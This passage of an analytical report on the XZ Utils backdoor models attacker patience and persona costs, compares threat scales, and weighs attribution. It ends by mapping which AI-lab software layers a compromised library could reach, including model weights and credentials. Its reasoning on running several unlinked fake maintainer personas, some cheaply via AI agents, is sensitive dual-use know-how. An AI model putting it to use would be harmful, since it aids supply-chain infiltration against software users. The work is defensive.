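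Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen, no stable arrangement does substantially better than one that takes from newcomers and gives to veterans. A cheat gains 1 immediately, so keeping an old name must be worth enough more than starting again under a new one to cancel that gain. The transfer from newcomers to veterans is the most efficient way to create this difference because it both lowers the value of a new name and raises the value of an old one.

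In practice, the dues expected of newcomers are usually milder. Some eBay sellers sent goods to established buyers immediately but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear. In open source, newcomers do chores and wait weeks for a reply. Tan's dues were of this kind, and some of the work was useful to Collin.

In the model, cheating gains a player 1 in any meeting, and the dues only have to outweigh that. Someone who publishes releases of XZ Utils can gain far more by cheating once, and never needs to return under another name. No probation that an honest volunteer would accept could outweigh that gain.

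The paper describes a closely related problem with entry fees. Suppose wealthy players mind losing a given sum only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If people stay ten rounds on average, the fee for a new name must be more than 100 to stop the wealthy from cheating and re-entering. A poor player's entire stay is worth only about 10, so any fee that deters the wealthy also keeps the poor out.

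A probation period favors people who can wait. Two years is long enough to drive away a student who will have a job and no free evenings by the end of it, but it hardly deters someone whose employer pays them to wait.

### Enemies who behave like friends

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. Only actions can show that a person is reliable, so people become credible by consistently giving accurate information or performing useful services. A good reputation is therefore worth building, but people sometimes benefit from exploiting it. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, argue that in politics, an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend for the sake of later opportunities, and partnerships last until someone exploits the other's trust.

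A clean record is weak evidence of honesty if it comes from a time when betrayal would have gained little, because an honest contributor and an attacker would both have produced it. An attacker with an unfinished payload would have used commit access harmlessly, as Tan did for months, though Collin could reasonably have taken this as a sign of honesty.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who repeatedly tells a decision-maker which of two situations holds. The decision-maker may be secretly biased. If they ever act on the bias, the adviser finds out and never gives them useful information again. When the possible bias is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is poor, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and raises them over time. A biased decision-maker then has a reason to imitate an honest one early on,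 and their reputation improves with each good decision. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow.

The adviser doesn't want to expose a biased partner on the first day, because that would end a relationship in which the adviser benefits from every honest-looking decision, even one made for bad reasons.

Open-source projects also raise the stakes step by step, from patches to commit access to releases, and they too get real work from people whose intentions they can't see. But the comparison fails at the last step, because in the model one of the two parties sets the stakes, and they rise for both sides together. Collin didn't control how much the right to publish XZ Utils was worth to an attacker. The distributions that loaded liblzma into sshd had raised that value without asking him.

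Restraint can also make the other side less careful. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who has a secret source but waits a while before acting on its information, to seem ignorant. The target then acts more openly, which makes the source more useful later.

### A small model of the wait

None of these papers estimates what an attacker gives up by waiting for a role like Tan's. The illustrative model below is not taken from them, and its numbers are invented.

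An attacker pays *c* a month to keep a persona active for *T* months. Each month there is a chance *h* that someone exposes the persona or that the opening disappears, as it nearly did with the change to libsystemd. If neither happens during the *T* months, the attack succeeds with probability *p* and brings a prize worth *V*. A dollar next month is worth only *d* dollars to the attacker today.

The attacker pays each month's cost only if the operation is still alive, and cares less about costs that lie further ahead. Both effects shrink the future by the same factor every month, *q* = *d*(1 − *h*). Starting the operation pays if

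*pVq*ᵀ > *c*(1 − *q*ᵀ)/(1 − *q*).

The left side is the expected prize as the attacker values it at the start. The right side is the sum of the monthly costs, valued the same way.

Two hypothetical attackers differ only in *d*. They have the same skill and the same budget of $10,000 a month. Both face 28 months of waiting and a 2 per cent monthly risk, so each has a 57 per cent chance of getting to the end.

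| | Patient attacker | Hurried attacker |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| Value today of $1 in a year's time | $0.94 | $0.28 |
| *q* | 0.9751 | 0.882 |
| *q*²⁸ | 0.494 | 0.030 |
| Expected cost, valued at the start | $203,000 | $82,000 |
| Expected prize *pV* needed | $412,000 | $2,766,000 |

The hurried attacker needs an expected prize of about $2.8 million, nearly seven times the patient attacker's $0.41 million. The hurried attacker's costs look lower only because this attacker also gives little weight to costs two years away.

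A discount factor of 0.90 discounts the future much more steeply than any normal interest rate. It might describe a gang whose members leave unless they get paid soon, or an office whose head has to show results this quarter. The patient attacker's 0.995 corresponds to an interest rate of about 6 per cent a year.

If we define patience as the longest wait an attacker will accept, we can use the same inequality to calculate it in months. For an expected prize of $1 million, the patient attacker would wait up to 49 months and the hurried one up to 20, so only the patient attacker would take on a job as long as the one at XZ Utils. This limit depends on the prize and the risk as well as on the attacker's character, so comparing two attackers' patience makes sense only for the same job.

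The model also gives a rule for when to strike. Suppose an attacker could strike now for an expected $1 million, or wait a month for a better position. The patient attacker should wait if the extra month adds more than about $36,000 to the expected prize, while the hurried attacker needs it to add about $145,000. A hurried attacker who had commit access to XZ Utils but no right to publish releases might well have settled for a cruder attack in early 2023.

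### When more patience stops helping

The monthly risk limits what patience can achieve. The next table keeps the cost at $10,000 a month and changes only *h*.

| Monthly risk *h* | Prize needed for 28 months, patient | Prize needed for 28 months, hurried | Longest wait for $1 million, patient | Longest wait for $1 million, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.30 million | $1.8 million | 80 months | 22 months |
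| 0.02 | $0.41 million | $2.8 million | 49 months | 20 months |
| 0.05 | $0.70 million | $5.5 million | 33 months | 17 months |
| 0.10 | $2.0 million | $19.2 million | 22 months | 14 months |

At a 10 per cent monthly risk, the patient attacker will wait only 22 months for $1 million, no longer than the hurried attacker would wait with no risk. Even someone who didn't mind waiting, with *d* equal to 1, would give up before the 23rd month. Risk enters the formula in the same way as impatience, so even a patient attacker has to hurry when the opening is likely to close.

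This makes *h* the more useful number for a defender, who can't change an attacker's attitude to time. Developers can raise *h* without looking for attackers, for instance by removing a dependency that nobody needs. But they would have to raise it a lot, because at 5 per cent a month the patient attacker still needs only $0.70 million.

Patience also matters little when the wait is short. For a one-month wait, the patient attacker needs a prize of $10,300 and the hurried one $11,300. For a year, the figures are $142,000 and $298,000, and the gap keeps widening as the wait gets longer.

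The prize an attacker needs is proportional to *c*. At $360 a month, the rough figure for a persona run mostly by AI agents, the patient attacker needs about $15,000 and the hurried one about $100,000, not counting the backdoor itself. If each also pays $168,000 for the backdoor at the end, as in the middle estimate for XZ Utils, they need $183,000 and $268,000. The hurried attacker then needs less than 1.5 times as much as the patient one, compared with about seven times as much before.

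Cheap personas therefore help hurried attackers most. Cutting the monthly cost of personas from $10,000 to $360 raises a hurried attacker's longest wait for an expected $1 million, net of the payload's cost, from 18 months to 44. The attacker is as impatient as before, but waiting now costs so little that the impatience hardly matters.

### Several personas at once

An attacker who can run several personas doesn't have to rely on one. Suppose each persona that lasts 28 months has a one-in-five chance of success, because most projects turn out to be poor targets or never have the right role open. Since some personas don't last that long, the overall chance of success for one persona is about 11 per cent. With ten independent personas, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70 per cent.

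That figure depends heavily on keeping the personas separate. We can split the 2 per cent monthly risk roughly equally between the chance that someone exposes a persona and the chance that its opening disappears. A lost opening harms only that persona, but an exposure may lead investigators to all the others, including abandoned ones, because their histories stay public.

| Number of personas | Chance of success if nothing links them | Chance of success if one exposure reveals them all |
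|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 17% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 70% | 5% |

If exposing one persona exposes the rest, three personas do better than one, but ten do worse. Each extra persona adds a chance of success but also a risk of getting caught, and with ten personas over 28 months, the added risk outweighs the added chance. Real operations would fall between the columns, because investigators miss some of the links between personas.

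An operator can easily link two personas by accident, through similar names or phrasing, a shared recovery address, or the same waking hours. Personas that help each other also leave public evidence of the connection, as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens probably did when they pressed for a new maintainer while Tan was available.

At $10,000 a month, nine extra personas add about $1.8 million to the patient attacker's expected costs, which would rule them out for most prizes. At $360 a month, they add only about $66,000, and the main reason to stop at three or four personas is the risk of exposing them all.

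Friedman and Resnick propose a way to make extra names hard to get without requiring people to reveal who they are. A trusted intermediary would issue each person only one certified name per community, using a cryptographic technique that keeps the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. This would burden honest users very little, but someone who wanted ten names would have to borrow the real identities of nine other people. The scheme would not stop an attacker who needs only one name and is willing to maintain its reputation.

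### What the model leaves out

The formula treats the attacker as one person with fixed preferences, but an operation that lasts years probably has staff. They resign, fall ill and get promoted, and a replacement must write like the persona and know what it has told people. Friedman and Resnick point out that the chance of staying in their game for another round acts much like a discount factor, so the formula can account for staff turnover in the same way. Adding a 2 per cent chance each month that the operator leaves and nobody can take over raises the amount the patient attacker needs from $0.41 million to about $0.58 million.

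A change of leadership can also end an operation. Suppose a patient agency starts one for an expected prize of $0.42 million, and a new director then arrives who discounts the future as steeply as the hurried attacker. After seven months, the director should close the operation, because finishing it would be worthwhile only for a prize of at least $1.1 million. After fourteen months, the director should narrowly let it continue, because the money already spent cannot be recovered and the remaining wait is half as long. The risk that management will cancel an operation is therefore highest early on. The model also keeps *h* constant, whereas at XZ Utils the danger probably rose sharply once the malicious files were public.

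An attacker might also buy a persona that someone else has grown. On the figures above, a patient grower who reliably found a buyer would break even at about $0.41 million for each persona that lasted 28 months. A hurried attacker whose expected prize was well above that but below $2.8 million would rather buy a persona than grow one. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis on markets in which people sell their names. In such a market, a good record is weaker evidence about the name's current holder. A buyer in open source would still have to learn the software and sound like the seller.

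The largest omission is the contributor who starts out honest. An attacker who bribes or threatens a maintainer of ten years' standing doesn't have to wait, but takes on the risks of recruiting an insider. Checking the maintainer's early work won't reveal a hidden purpose, because there wasn't one.

Coercion also has a time limit, at least in a related case. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, by Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, models a double agent whom two rival intelligence agencies force to serve both. The arrangement lasts only while each agency believes enough in the agent to continue. In the model it always collapses eventually, partly because the risks to survival compound, as they do for a persona. A coerced maintainer might last longer than a double agent, since a small software project watches its members far less closely than an intelligence agency does. The time limit may also matter little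 to an attacker who coerces a maintainer, because the attacker may need only one release.

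## Is patience independent of an attacker's resources?

The two attackers in the model had the same skill and budget and differed only in how willing they were to wait. Among real attackers, patience might correlate so strongly with budget that a planner who knows an attacker's budget can guess their patience.

Saying that patience is independent of resources could mean that we can describe an attacker's patience without mentioning budget, that attackers with similar budgets differ in how long they will wait, or that waiting can get a poor attacker something a rich one would buy. The first can be true even if richer attackers tend to be more patient, just as we can state a person's height without mentioning weight even though tall people tend to be heavier. Whether patience can make up for a lack of money depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

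Patience is easy to describe separately from resources if it means the longest wait an attacker will accept. But on most scales that security planners have built, time increases together with staff and money, and the XZ operation fits those scales badly.

### Time in RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts and sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity. For each level, it compares an operation with an imaginary team.

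| Level | Team | Time | Budget | What the team already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: "Amateur attempts" | One person with "some limited professional expertise in information security" | "several days" | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: "Professional opportunistic efforts" | One person "broadly capable in information security" | "several weeks" | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
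| OC3: "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" | Ten "experienced professionals in information security", or an insider | "several months" | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
| OC4: "Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 100 people from "a variety of relevant professions" | "a year" | Up to $10 million | "vast infrastructure" and state resources such as legal cover |
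| OC5: "Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" | 1,000 people with expertise "years ahead of the (public) state of the art" | "years" | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure "developed over decades" |

RAND's researchers deliberately made time, budget and infrastructure grow together at every level of their attacker scale. They acknowledge that attackers vary in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, but write that they "simplify these factors into a single scale". Each level includes the capacities of all the lower ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the scale from model weights to the techniques behind AI models, and reprints all five definitions word for word.

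The levels rate operations rather than organisations, so we can place XZ without knowing who paid for it. The cost estimates given earlier place it in OC3. The high estimate is below $1 million, the low one is well above OC2's $10,000 budget, and nothing on the public record requires more than ten people. But 28 months passed between Tan's first patch and the first malicious release, and only OC5 allows for an operation lasting "years".

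A defender of the scale could answer that its times measure effort, so a hundred people working for a year count as 100 person-years. The middle estimate for XZ was 2,610 hours, which ten professionals could complete in under seven weeks. On this reading, the operation fits comfortably within OC3, but the scale doesn't measure calendar time. The definition then doesn't support treating "several months" as the longest an OC3 attacker will wait.

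RAND has already made one exception to the rule that an attacker's resources all rise together. OC3 groups criminal teams of ten with insiders, who have far less money and expertise but significant access to the organisation they attack. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment. By 2023 Tan was also an insider, but only in XZ Utils, not in the organisations that used it. A patient attacker with little money could be a second exception if they had obtained a position that money would usually buy.

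### A separate column at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, listed time in its own column in *Generic Threat Profiles* (Duggan, 2005). The paper defined implementation time as the total time that an organisation "can tolerate" in planning, developing and deploying an attack, which is very close to the definition of patience used here.

Duggan's table still ties implementation time to money. Of its six categories, only the top two have times of "years" or more, and both have high funding. Category IV, a poorly funded group with tens of members, strong technical skills and great secrecy, sounds like an attacker who might try a long infiltration, but its implementation time is "months". Duggan wrote that the table leaves out many combinations and that its entries are approximations, so it doesn't rule out a poor group that waits longer.

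Two years later, *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) changed the arrangement by grouping time, intensity and stealth as signs of commitment, and staff, knowledge and access as resources. It dropped the funding column, partly because the value of money changes, and treated funding as a "multiplier" that can strengthen other attributes without changing an attacker's level.

Sandia's new matrix includes an attacker who is, at least on paper, weak and patient. The matrix has eight levels, with Level 1 the most dangerous. Attackers at the top three levels can spend years on an attack. So can those at Level 7, a group with tens of technical staff but only novice knowledge and no way to place a member inside a restricted system. Levels 4, 5 and 6 are all more dangerous than Level 7, yet they have only "weeks to months".

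Duggan and colleagues say that no attribute inherently depends on another, but they also list some that go together. For example, they say that groups with more technical staff necessarily have more knowledge and better access, and that one person or a handful will never have expert knowledge. None of these rules links time to staff or knowledge. This result is weaker than it may look, because the matrix rests on the judgement of experienced analysts, who found a patient group of novices plausible but did not count actual cases.

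If a small team ran the XZ attack, it fits no row in this matrix, because the payload took expert knowledge and no row combines that with a handful of people. Duggan and colleagues tell analysts to choose the nearest level when none fits exactly. For XZ that is probably Level 3, which has high stealth, high computer knowledge and a timescale of "months to years". But Level 3 also has "tens of tens" of technical staff, organised in many small groups. An analyst who chose it for the long timescale could easily start looking for a large organisation that nobody had observed.

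In the same study, the inference from effects to organisation was shaky for the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonian websites. The researchers placed the attacks in the top three levels on the assumption that one organisation was behind them, but warned that they would have to redo the analysis if several separate groups had shared the same aim.

*Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) keeps the eight levels for assessing threats to US civilian agencies and compares them with Cyber Prep, a method from the research organisation MITRE. Cyber Prep rates capability, intent and targeting separately, so it can describe an attacker who is highly capable but only weakly motivated. Targeting includes how persistently an attacker pursues a particular organisation, which is closer to a separate score for patience, but an attacker who tries a new break-in every week is persistent without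 being patient.

### Adding time to skill

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products, evaluators rate an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it needs, and for how much access to the product the attacker must have. An attack that takes no more than a day gets no points for time, and one that takes over six months gets 19. Needing experts in several fields adds 8. An attack reaches the highest band, "beyond high", at 25 points.

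By analogy, XZ would get 19 points for time and at least 6 for expertise, enough for the highest band even without the other factors. Most of those points are for time, and a seven-month operation would have got the same 19 as a 28-month one.

Adding the scores treats time and expertise as interchangeable. But evaluators use the points to rate an attack that somebody has already worked out, not to predict that a beginner who keeps trying for seven months will succeed. In the standard, time also means the time needed to find a weakness and develop an attack, whereas Tan spent much of the time becoming a familiar name.

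| Scale | Nearest category for XZ | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's five levels | OC3, by staff and cost | The wait was far longer than "several months" |
| Sandia's six categories (2005) | Category II | XZ needed more skill and probably far fewer people; on the low cost estimate, its funding was only medium |
| Sandia's eight levels (2007) | Level 3 | Nothing shows such a large technical staff |
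| Common Criteria points | Beyond high | Every wait over six months counts the same |

### Who ran the XZ operation

These placements concern the size of the operation, not the wealth of its owner, which nobody has publicly established. FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026) still described the developer's identity as unknown in July 2026. The article introduced a new book about the case, and FOSS Force added a warning the same day that AI had probably written the book.

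The most detailed public argument about Tan's location took place in April 2024 on the mailing list where Freund had published his warning. In Openwall's *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), Alejandro Colomar counted the time zones recorded in Tan's commits. Of 690 commits, 676 were set eight hours ahead of UTC, the international reference time, as clocks are in China, Taiwan, the Philippines and part of Siberia. Ten were set three hours ahead and four were set two hours ahead. Colomar suspected that Tan had made those 14 commits while travelling to an intelligence agency for special work.

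Hess (2024) offered a more mundane explanation in the same thread, pointing out that Collin had committed many of the 14 exceptions, apparently from patches Tan had sent him. Collin is Finnish, and Finland is two hours ahead of UTC in winter and three in summer. Another poster on Openwall (2024) added that anyone can fake a time zone, so there was no reliable way to tell where Tan was, and asked people to stop speculating because it might stir up hatred.

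Another contributor to Openwall (2024) ignored the time zones and analysed the underlying timestamps, which don't depend on them. About 85 per cent of Tan's commits fell between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC, or about 91 per cent excluding the hectic months of 2024. The contributor called this work in progress and was not fully confident in it. False timestamps are harder to keep up than a false time zone because they have to match the dates that other people's computers put on emails and replies.

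Those five hours run from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. in China, and fall in the afternoon and early evening in Finland and the morning in New York. The pattern could come from a Chinese hobbyist with a day job, an employee in eastern Europe who spent half of each day on Tan, or an American who did this work first each day. It suggests a routine and fits the assumption that keeping Tan active was part-time work, though a commit's timestamp doesn't show how long the work behind it took.

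The same contributor noted on Openwall (2024) that analysts had attributed other operations to Israel partly because the attackers stopped on Friday evenings and Saturdays and worked on Sundays. Tan's commits didn't show that pattern. This makes it less likely that Tan kept that working week, but it is weak evidence for ruling out a country where people keep many different hours.

Securelist notes that the malicious commits of 23 to 26 February and 8 and 9 March 2024 came at unusual times for Tan. It suggests that a second person may have used the account, that Tan was in a hurry, or that part of a team needed to work without interruption. A hurry seems enough to explain the timing, since honest programmers also work odd hours around a release. The February commits were made around the release of version 5.6.0, and the March commits came just after Red Hat's testers had run into the payload's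 faults.

Securelist also traced an internet address that Tan may have used on 29 March to a Witopia server in Singapore. Witopia is a commercial service that hides its customers' real addresses. Anyone can subscribe, so we can infer almost nothing from this about Tan's location or wealth.

The operation's long discipline shows that the attacker was patient, but it is much weaker evidence of how much money they had. An intelligence agency would have the training and the motive to keep up a false identity for over two years. But the attacker also made mistakes with Tan's name and released a faulty payload, and Securelist describes the operation as planned in advance "but somewhat clumsily executed".

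Many observers nevertheless suspect a state. Akamai's *Backdoor no XZ Utils*, the Portuguese edition of the company's analysis, notes that state-sponsored attackers usually run such long operations, but that nobody had made a specific attribution. Securelist finds only one major supply chain attack with a comparable focus on the build process, the compromise of the software company SolarWinds. It links that attack to APT29, a group that Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. The similar method is weak evidence that the same group carried out both attacks, especially since the SolarWinds method was already famous.

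A state agency or one of its contractors is still the best guess, mainly because of the payload, which took rare expertise to build. Its single-key design also suits someone who wants quiet access to chosen servers over a long period. The length of the operation should count for less. If analysts assume that anyone who waits two years must be a state, they will attribute long operations to states, and those attributions will then seem to confirm the assumption.

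If a state ran the XZ operation, the case shows that a multi-year infiltration can be inexpensive, but not that attackers with little money will wait years. The state may have had billions of dollars, but the operation cost less than a million by any of the estimates.

### Long and short waits elsewhere

Testing whether patience varies independently of budget requires evidence from other attacks. The 2018 attack on event-stream, a JavaScript package, resembled the XZ attack but took much less time. The package's maintainer, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it and gave publishing rights to a stranger who had offered to take over. Within about a month, the package was pulling in hidden code that tried to steal from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The attacker apparently needed little money or patience because Tarr wanted to give up the job.

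The best candidate for a patient attacker without state backing comes from browser extensions. In December 2025 the company Koi Security reported on an operator it calls ShadyPanda. Some of the operator's extensions had been in the official stores since 2018 or 2019. They behaved normally for years and gained users, then received a malicious update in 2024. An extension needs little upkeep and updates itself on users' machines, so waiting with one takes far fewer resources than waiting as a maintainer.

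But the owner of an extension that behaved well for years may not have been waiting to attack. They may have started with an honest product and turned to crime later, or bought the extension from someone else. Koi also connects ShadyPanda to other extensions that earned money through fraud in the meantime. An attacker with income along the way needs less patience than one who lives on savings until the attack.

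Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, waited after breaking in. In February 2024 CISA and its partners reported that the group had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They believed it was positioning itself to disrupt them in a crisis. Such a wait has no fixed end, since the crisis may never come, and few criminal businesses could accept that.

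A state-backed group may choose a method of attack that works for only a few hours. In March 2026, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, and published two malicious versions, which stayed available for about three hours. Google attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

A case from October 2026 shows why the length of an attack can mislead us about the attacker's patience. Arghire (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign*, reported that someone had tampered several times with AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, and that for several short periods users received software that installs a backdoor called ShinyRoad. We can learn from the length of each period how long users were at risk, but not how long the attacker had prepared. An attacker who stops quickly and returns later may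 be showing restraint, since fewer people have a chance to notice a malicious download that is available only briefly.

| Attack | Known or possible wait | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| axios (2026) | Short; the bad versions were available for hours | Large, if Google's attribution is right |
| event-stream (2018) | About a month after the handover | Apparently small |
| AOMEI Backupper (2026) | Unclear; the attacker returned several times | Unclear |
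| XZ Utils (2021–2024) | At least 28 months | Unknown owner; the operation probably cost under $1 million |
| Browser extensions (reported 2025) | About five years, if the owner planned it from the start | Unclear, with income from other fraud |
| Volt Typhoon (reported 2024) | At least five years after breaking in | Large |

The table gives good evidence that well-resourced groups differ in how long they take, but much less evidence about how long they could have waited. A short attack doesn't show that the attacker was impatient. The group behind the axios attack, for example, might have waited three years for a more valuable target.

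To show that patience is independent of budget, we would want examples of poorly funded attackers who waited for years and well-funded attackers who gave up. The extensions may be an example of the first kind, subject to the doubts already mentioned. Examples of the second kind would be hard to find because attackers who gave up would have left little evidence.

People can maintain a small library for years without much money or an institution behind them. Collin maintained XZ Utils from 2009 without pay, and many other volunteers look after their projects for a decade or more. Malicious people who would do the same for a distant payoff must be much rarer, but a small budget is unlikely to stop them.

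### The operations nobody counts

RAND's researchers warn that estimates based only on detected attacks would systematically understate advanced ones. Many national security experts told them that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The researchers also write that most advanced persistent threats, the field's term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time, go undiscovered for years. Because the term combines skill with persistence, it makes it awkward to talk about an unskilled attacker who persists.

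Slow operations would be underrepresented in the record even if nobody kept secrets. Suppose attackers begin 100 quick operations and 100 slow ones every year. A quick one takes a month, while a slow one takes three years and has a 2 per cent chance of failing each month. After five years, about 490 quick operations have finished. Only the 200 slow ones from the first two years have had time to finish, and about 97 of them have survived. Slow operations therefore make up half of all attempts but only about one in six completed attacks.

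If a slow operation also stays hidden for two years after it succeeds, nobody will have found a single one by then.

Operations that collapsed are even harder to count. When a systemd developer removes a dependency that an attacker was relying on, the attacker may stop sending patches, which looks to everyone else like a volunteer who got a new job. Investigators might notice such abandoned accounts if they looked for them, but they would find a record of useful work and no evidence of wrongdoing.

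A well-known discovery can reveal some of the missing cases. Securelist noted in April 2024 that OpenSSF had identified similar approaches to maintainers of other projects, and that XZ was probably not an isolated incident. Without the XZ discovery, these pushy emails from strangers who wanted to become maintainers would have seemed a normal nuisance.

The bias affects our picture of who the attackers are as well as how many there are. The long operations that people find may be the careless ones, so the typical patient attacker could be more skilled than Tan. Poorly funded attackers may also fail more often, which would leave well-funded ones overrepresented among those who finish. We can't tell from the known cases which effect is larger. The cases are consistent with almost only states waiting for years, but also with many small groups trying and nearly all of them giving up.

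### What waiting can replace

If patience can make up for a lack of money, it should get an attacker something that others needed more skill or money to obtain. Securelist compares XZ with earlier supply chain attacks and finds that gaining full access to a development environment takes much less technical skill through social engineering, or manipulating people. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders kept covert access to the company's systems and used a program called SUNSPOT to detect the right build and insert malicious code into it. Tan gained a comparable position in the XZ project by answering emails and fixing bugs.

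Experts on AI security also think attacks through people depend less on resources than other attacks do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for a workshop in May 2025. The experts rated threats from human intelligence, which include bribery and placing a candidate in a job, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. This suggests that a small budget is less of a disadvantage when an attack depends on people. Some of these attacks have little to do with patience, however, since an employee may give away a secret over a single dinner.

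Patience can't replace every resource. Tan gained the right to publish a release by waiting, but still needed a payload. An attacker who couldn't pay for one could have spent the wait learning to write it, but that is less likely to work than hiring someone who already knows how. A small group also couldn't gain some of the resources in OC4 and OC5 by waiting, such as legal cover or the ability to intercept a country's communications.

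Another limit is that patience helps only when the person who controls access wants to see commitment first. In the event-stream case, Tarr asked for hardly any, so a longer wait would have gained the attacker little. Patience therefore replaces money best at targets that are careful enough to make newcomers wait but have no other way of judging them.

### Why one ranking may still be good enough

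Institutions that pay salaries can wait more easily than anyone else. An employee who runs a persona gets paid every month, whether or not the operation succeeds. The employer can replace staff who leave, run several personas and accept that most will fail. RAND similarly points out that a state that has already built its infrastructure pays much less for one more attack than an outsider starting from nothing. If large budgets and long waits usually occur together, a scale that combines them will usually be right.

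Planners also have good reasons to want few categories. RAND observes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels, and that organisations left to define their own needs can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires, which is a problem when the public depends on the result. Mateski and colleagues also count the small number of levels in Sandia's matrix as an advantage, because an analyst can look for the closest match instead of searching a large space. Three grades of patience for each of RAND's five levels would make fifteen categories, which few people would use consistently.

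The single ranking also does no harm at the top, because an organisation that can resist OC5 has already prepared for attackers who take years. It causes problems lower down, when an organisation plans for OC3 and assumes that a group with less than $1 million will give up within months. XZ is a reason to doubt that assumption, whoever was behind it, because the operation lasted more than two years within an OC3 budget. The assumption will become riskier if AI agents make personas as cheap to maintain as the earlier estimates suggest, since a small group could then wait almost as easily as a salaried one.

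A planner can correct for this without a new scale. RAND invites readers to find the level that fits best and adapt their defences where an attacker differs from it. For most attacks, such as guessing passwords or exploiting a known flaw, an attacker's willingness to wait three years makes little difference, and the existing level is adequate. Where access depends on a reputation that anyone can build over time, the planner should assume that even an OC3 attacker may have started years ago.

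## What a patient contributor could reach inside an AI lab

What an attacker gains from years of work on a library depends on where a lab runs it. The same compression library may be on an engineer's laptop, on the machine that builds the lab's apps, and on the servers that run its newest model. A malicious version could read the engineer's files on the laptop, and on one of the servers it might share memory with the model weights.

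Model weights are usually the most valuable thing in an AI lab. RAND cites a reported computing cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computing power to run it. The middle estimate for the cost of the XZ operation is about a three-hundredth of GPT-4's training cost, so stealing weights would easily justify the wait if a backdoored library were enough to do it. But in most places where a lab might run the library, the backdoor would not be enough to steal the weights.

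### From the operating system to the coding assistant

AI labs train and run their large models on Linux servers, so the lowest layer of their software is a Linux distribution and its base libraries, which normally include XZ Utils. Drivers let programs use the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic. Labs package many of their programs as containers, and Kubernetes, an open-source system that OpenAI has used for its research clusters, spreads containers over many machines and restarts them when they fail. Software at this level often has full access to a machine, so a malicious version could read anything there, including credentials and any loaded model weights.

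Training frameworks do the calculations that turn training data into weights. PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Google's JAX are the best known. A malicious framework could read the data and the weights, and could also change the weights during training without copying anything.

Serving software loads a trained model's weights and uses them to answer users' requests. One open-source example, vLLM, belongs to the same foundation as PyTorch. Malicious code in such a program would run alongside the weights and could also see what users ask.

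Some AI software never handles model weights. LiteLLM, for example, is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services run by other companies. A malicious version could still steal the keys to those services and any other credentials on the machine.

Developer tools are the layer furthest from the weights. They include code editors, their extensions, and coding agents, which are AI programs that edit code and run commands. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains that an editor extension has the permissions of the editor and its user, so a tampered one gets immediate access to local files and source code. In May 2026 someone published a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations. StepSecurity found that the malicious version began running within seconds of a developer opening a project and collected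 credentials for GitHub, cloud services and Kubernetes. Frontier models are usually too large to store on a developer's laptop, but the laptop may well hold credentials for the systems that store them.

| Layer | Examples | What a malicious version could reach directly |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution, drivers and containers | Debian, graphics drivers, Kubernetes | Potentially everything on the machine, including any weights |
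| Training frameworks | PyTorch, JAX | Training data, and the weights as they form |
| Serving software | vLLM | Finished weights and users' requests |
| Libraries that connect to AI services | LiteLLM | Keys to those services, and other credentials |
| Developer tools and coding agents | Editor extensions | One person's files, source code and credentials |

### Packages that nobody chose

Engineers choose only some of the packages they install. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that people might have received one of the malicious versions of its library as a transitive dependency, for example through a framework for building AI agents.

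Labs don't publish complete lists of the packages they install, but some of those packages are very popular. Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, is downloaded over 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. Many of these downloads are presumably automated systems fetching the same package repeatedly, so the figure is a poor measure of how many users Axios has, but it gives a rough idea of how fast a bad version can spread.

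The number of packages matters because small risks add up. Suppose a lab uses 300 packages, and each has one chance in a thousand of shipping a malicious version in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 26 per cent. With 1,000 packages, it is 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a lab with a large stack could reasonably trust each package and still expect a bad one within a few years.

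When more people can publish a package, thieves have more accounts to try to steal. A patient contributor, however, has the best chance of earning the right to publish when a single tired person does all the work. The usual remedy for a project that depends on one person is to find a second maintainer, but at XZ Utils that second maintainer was the attacker, Jia Tan.

### Attacks that have reached AI software

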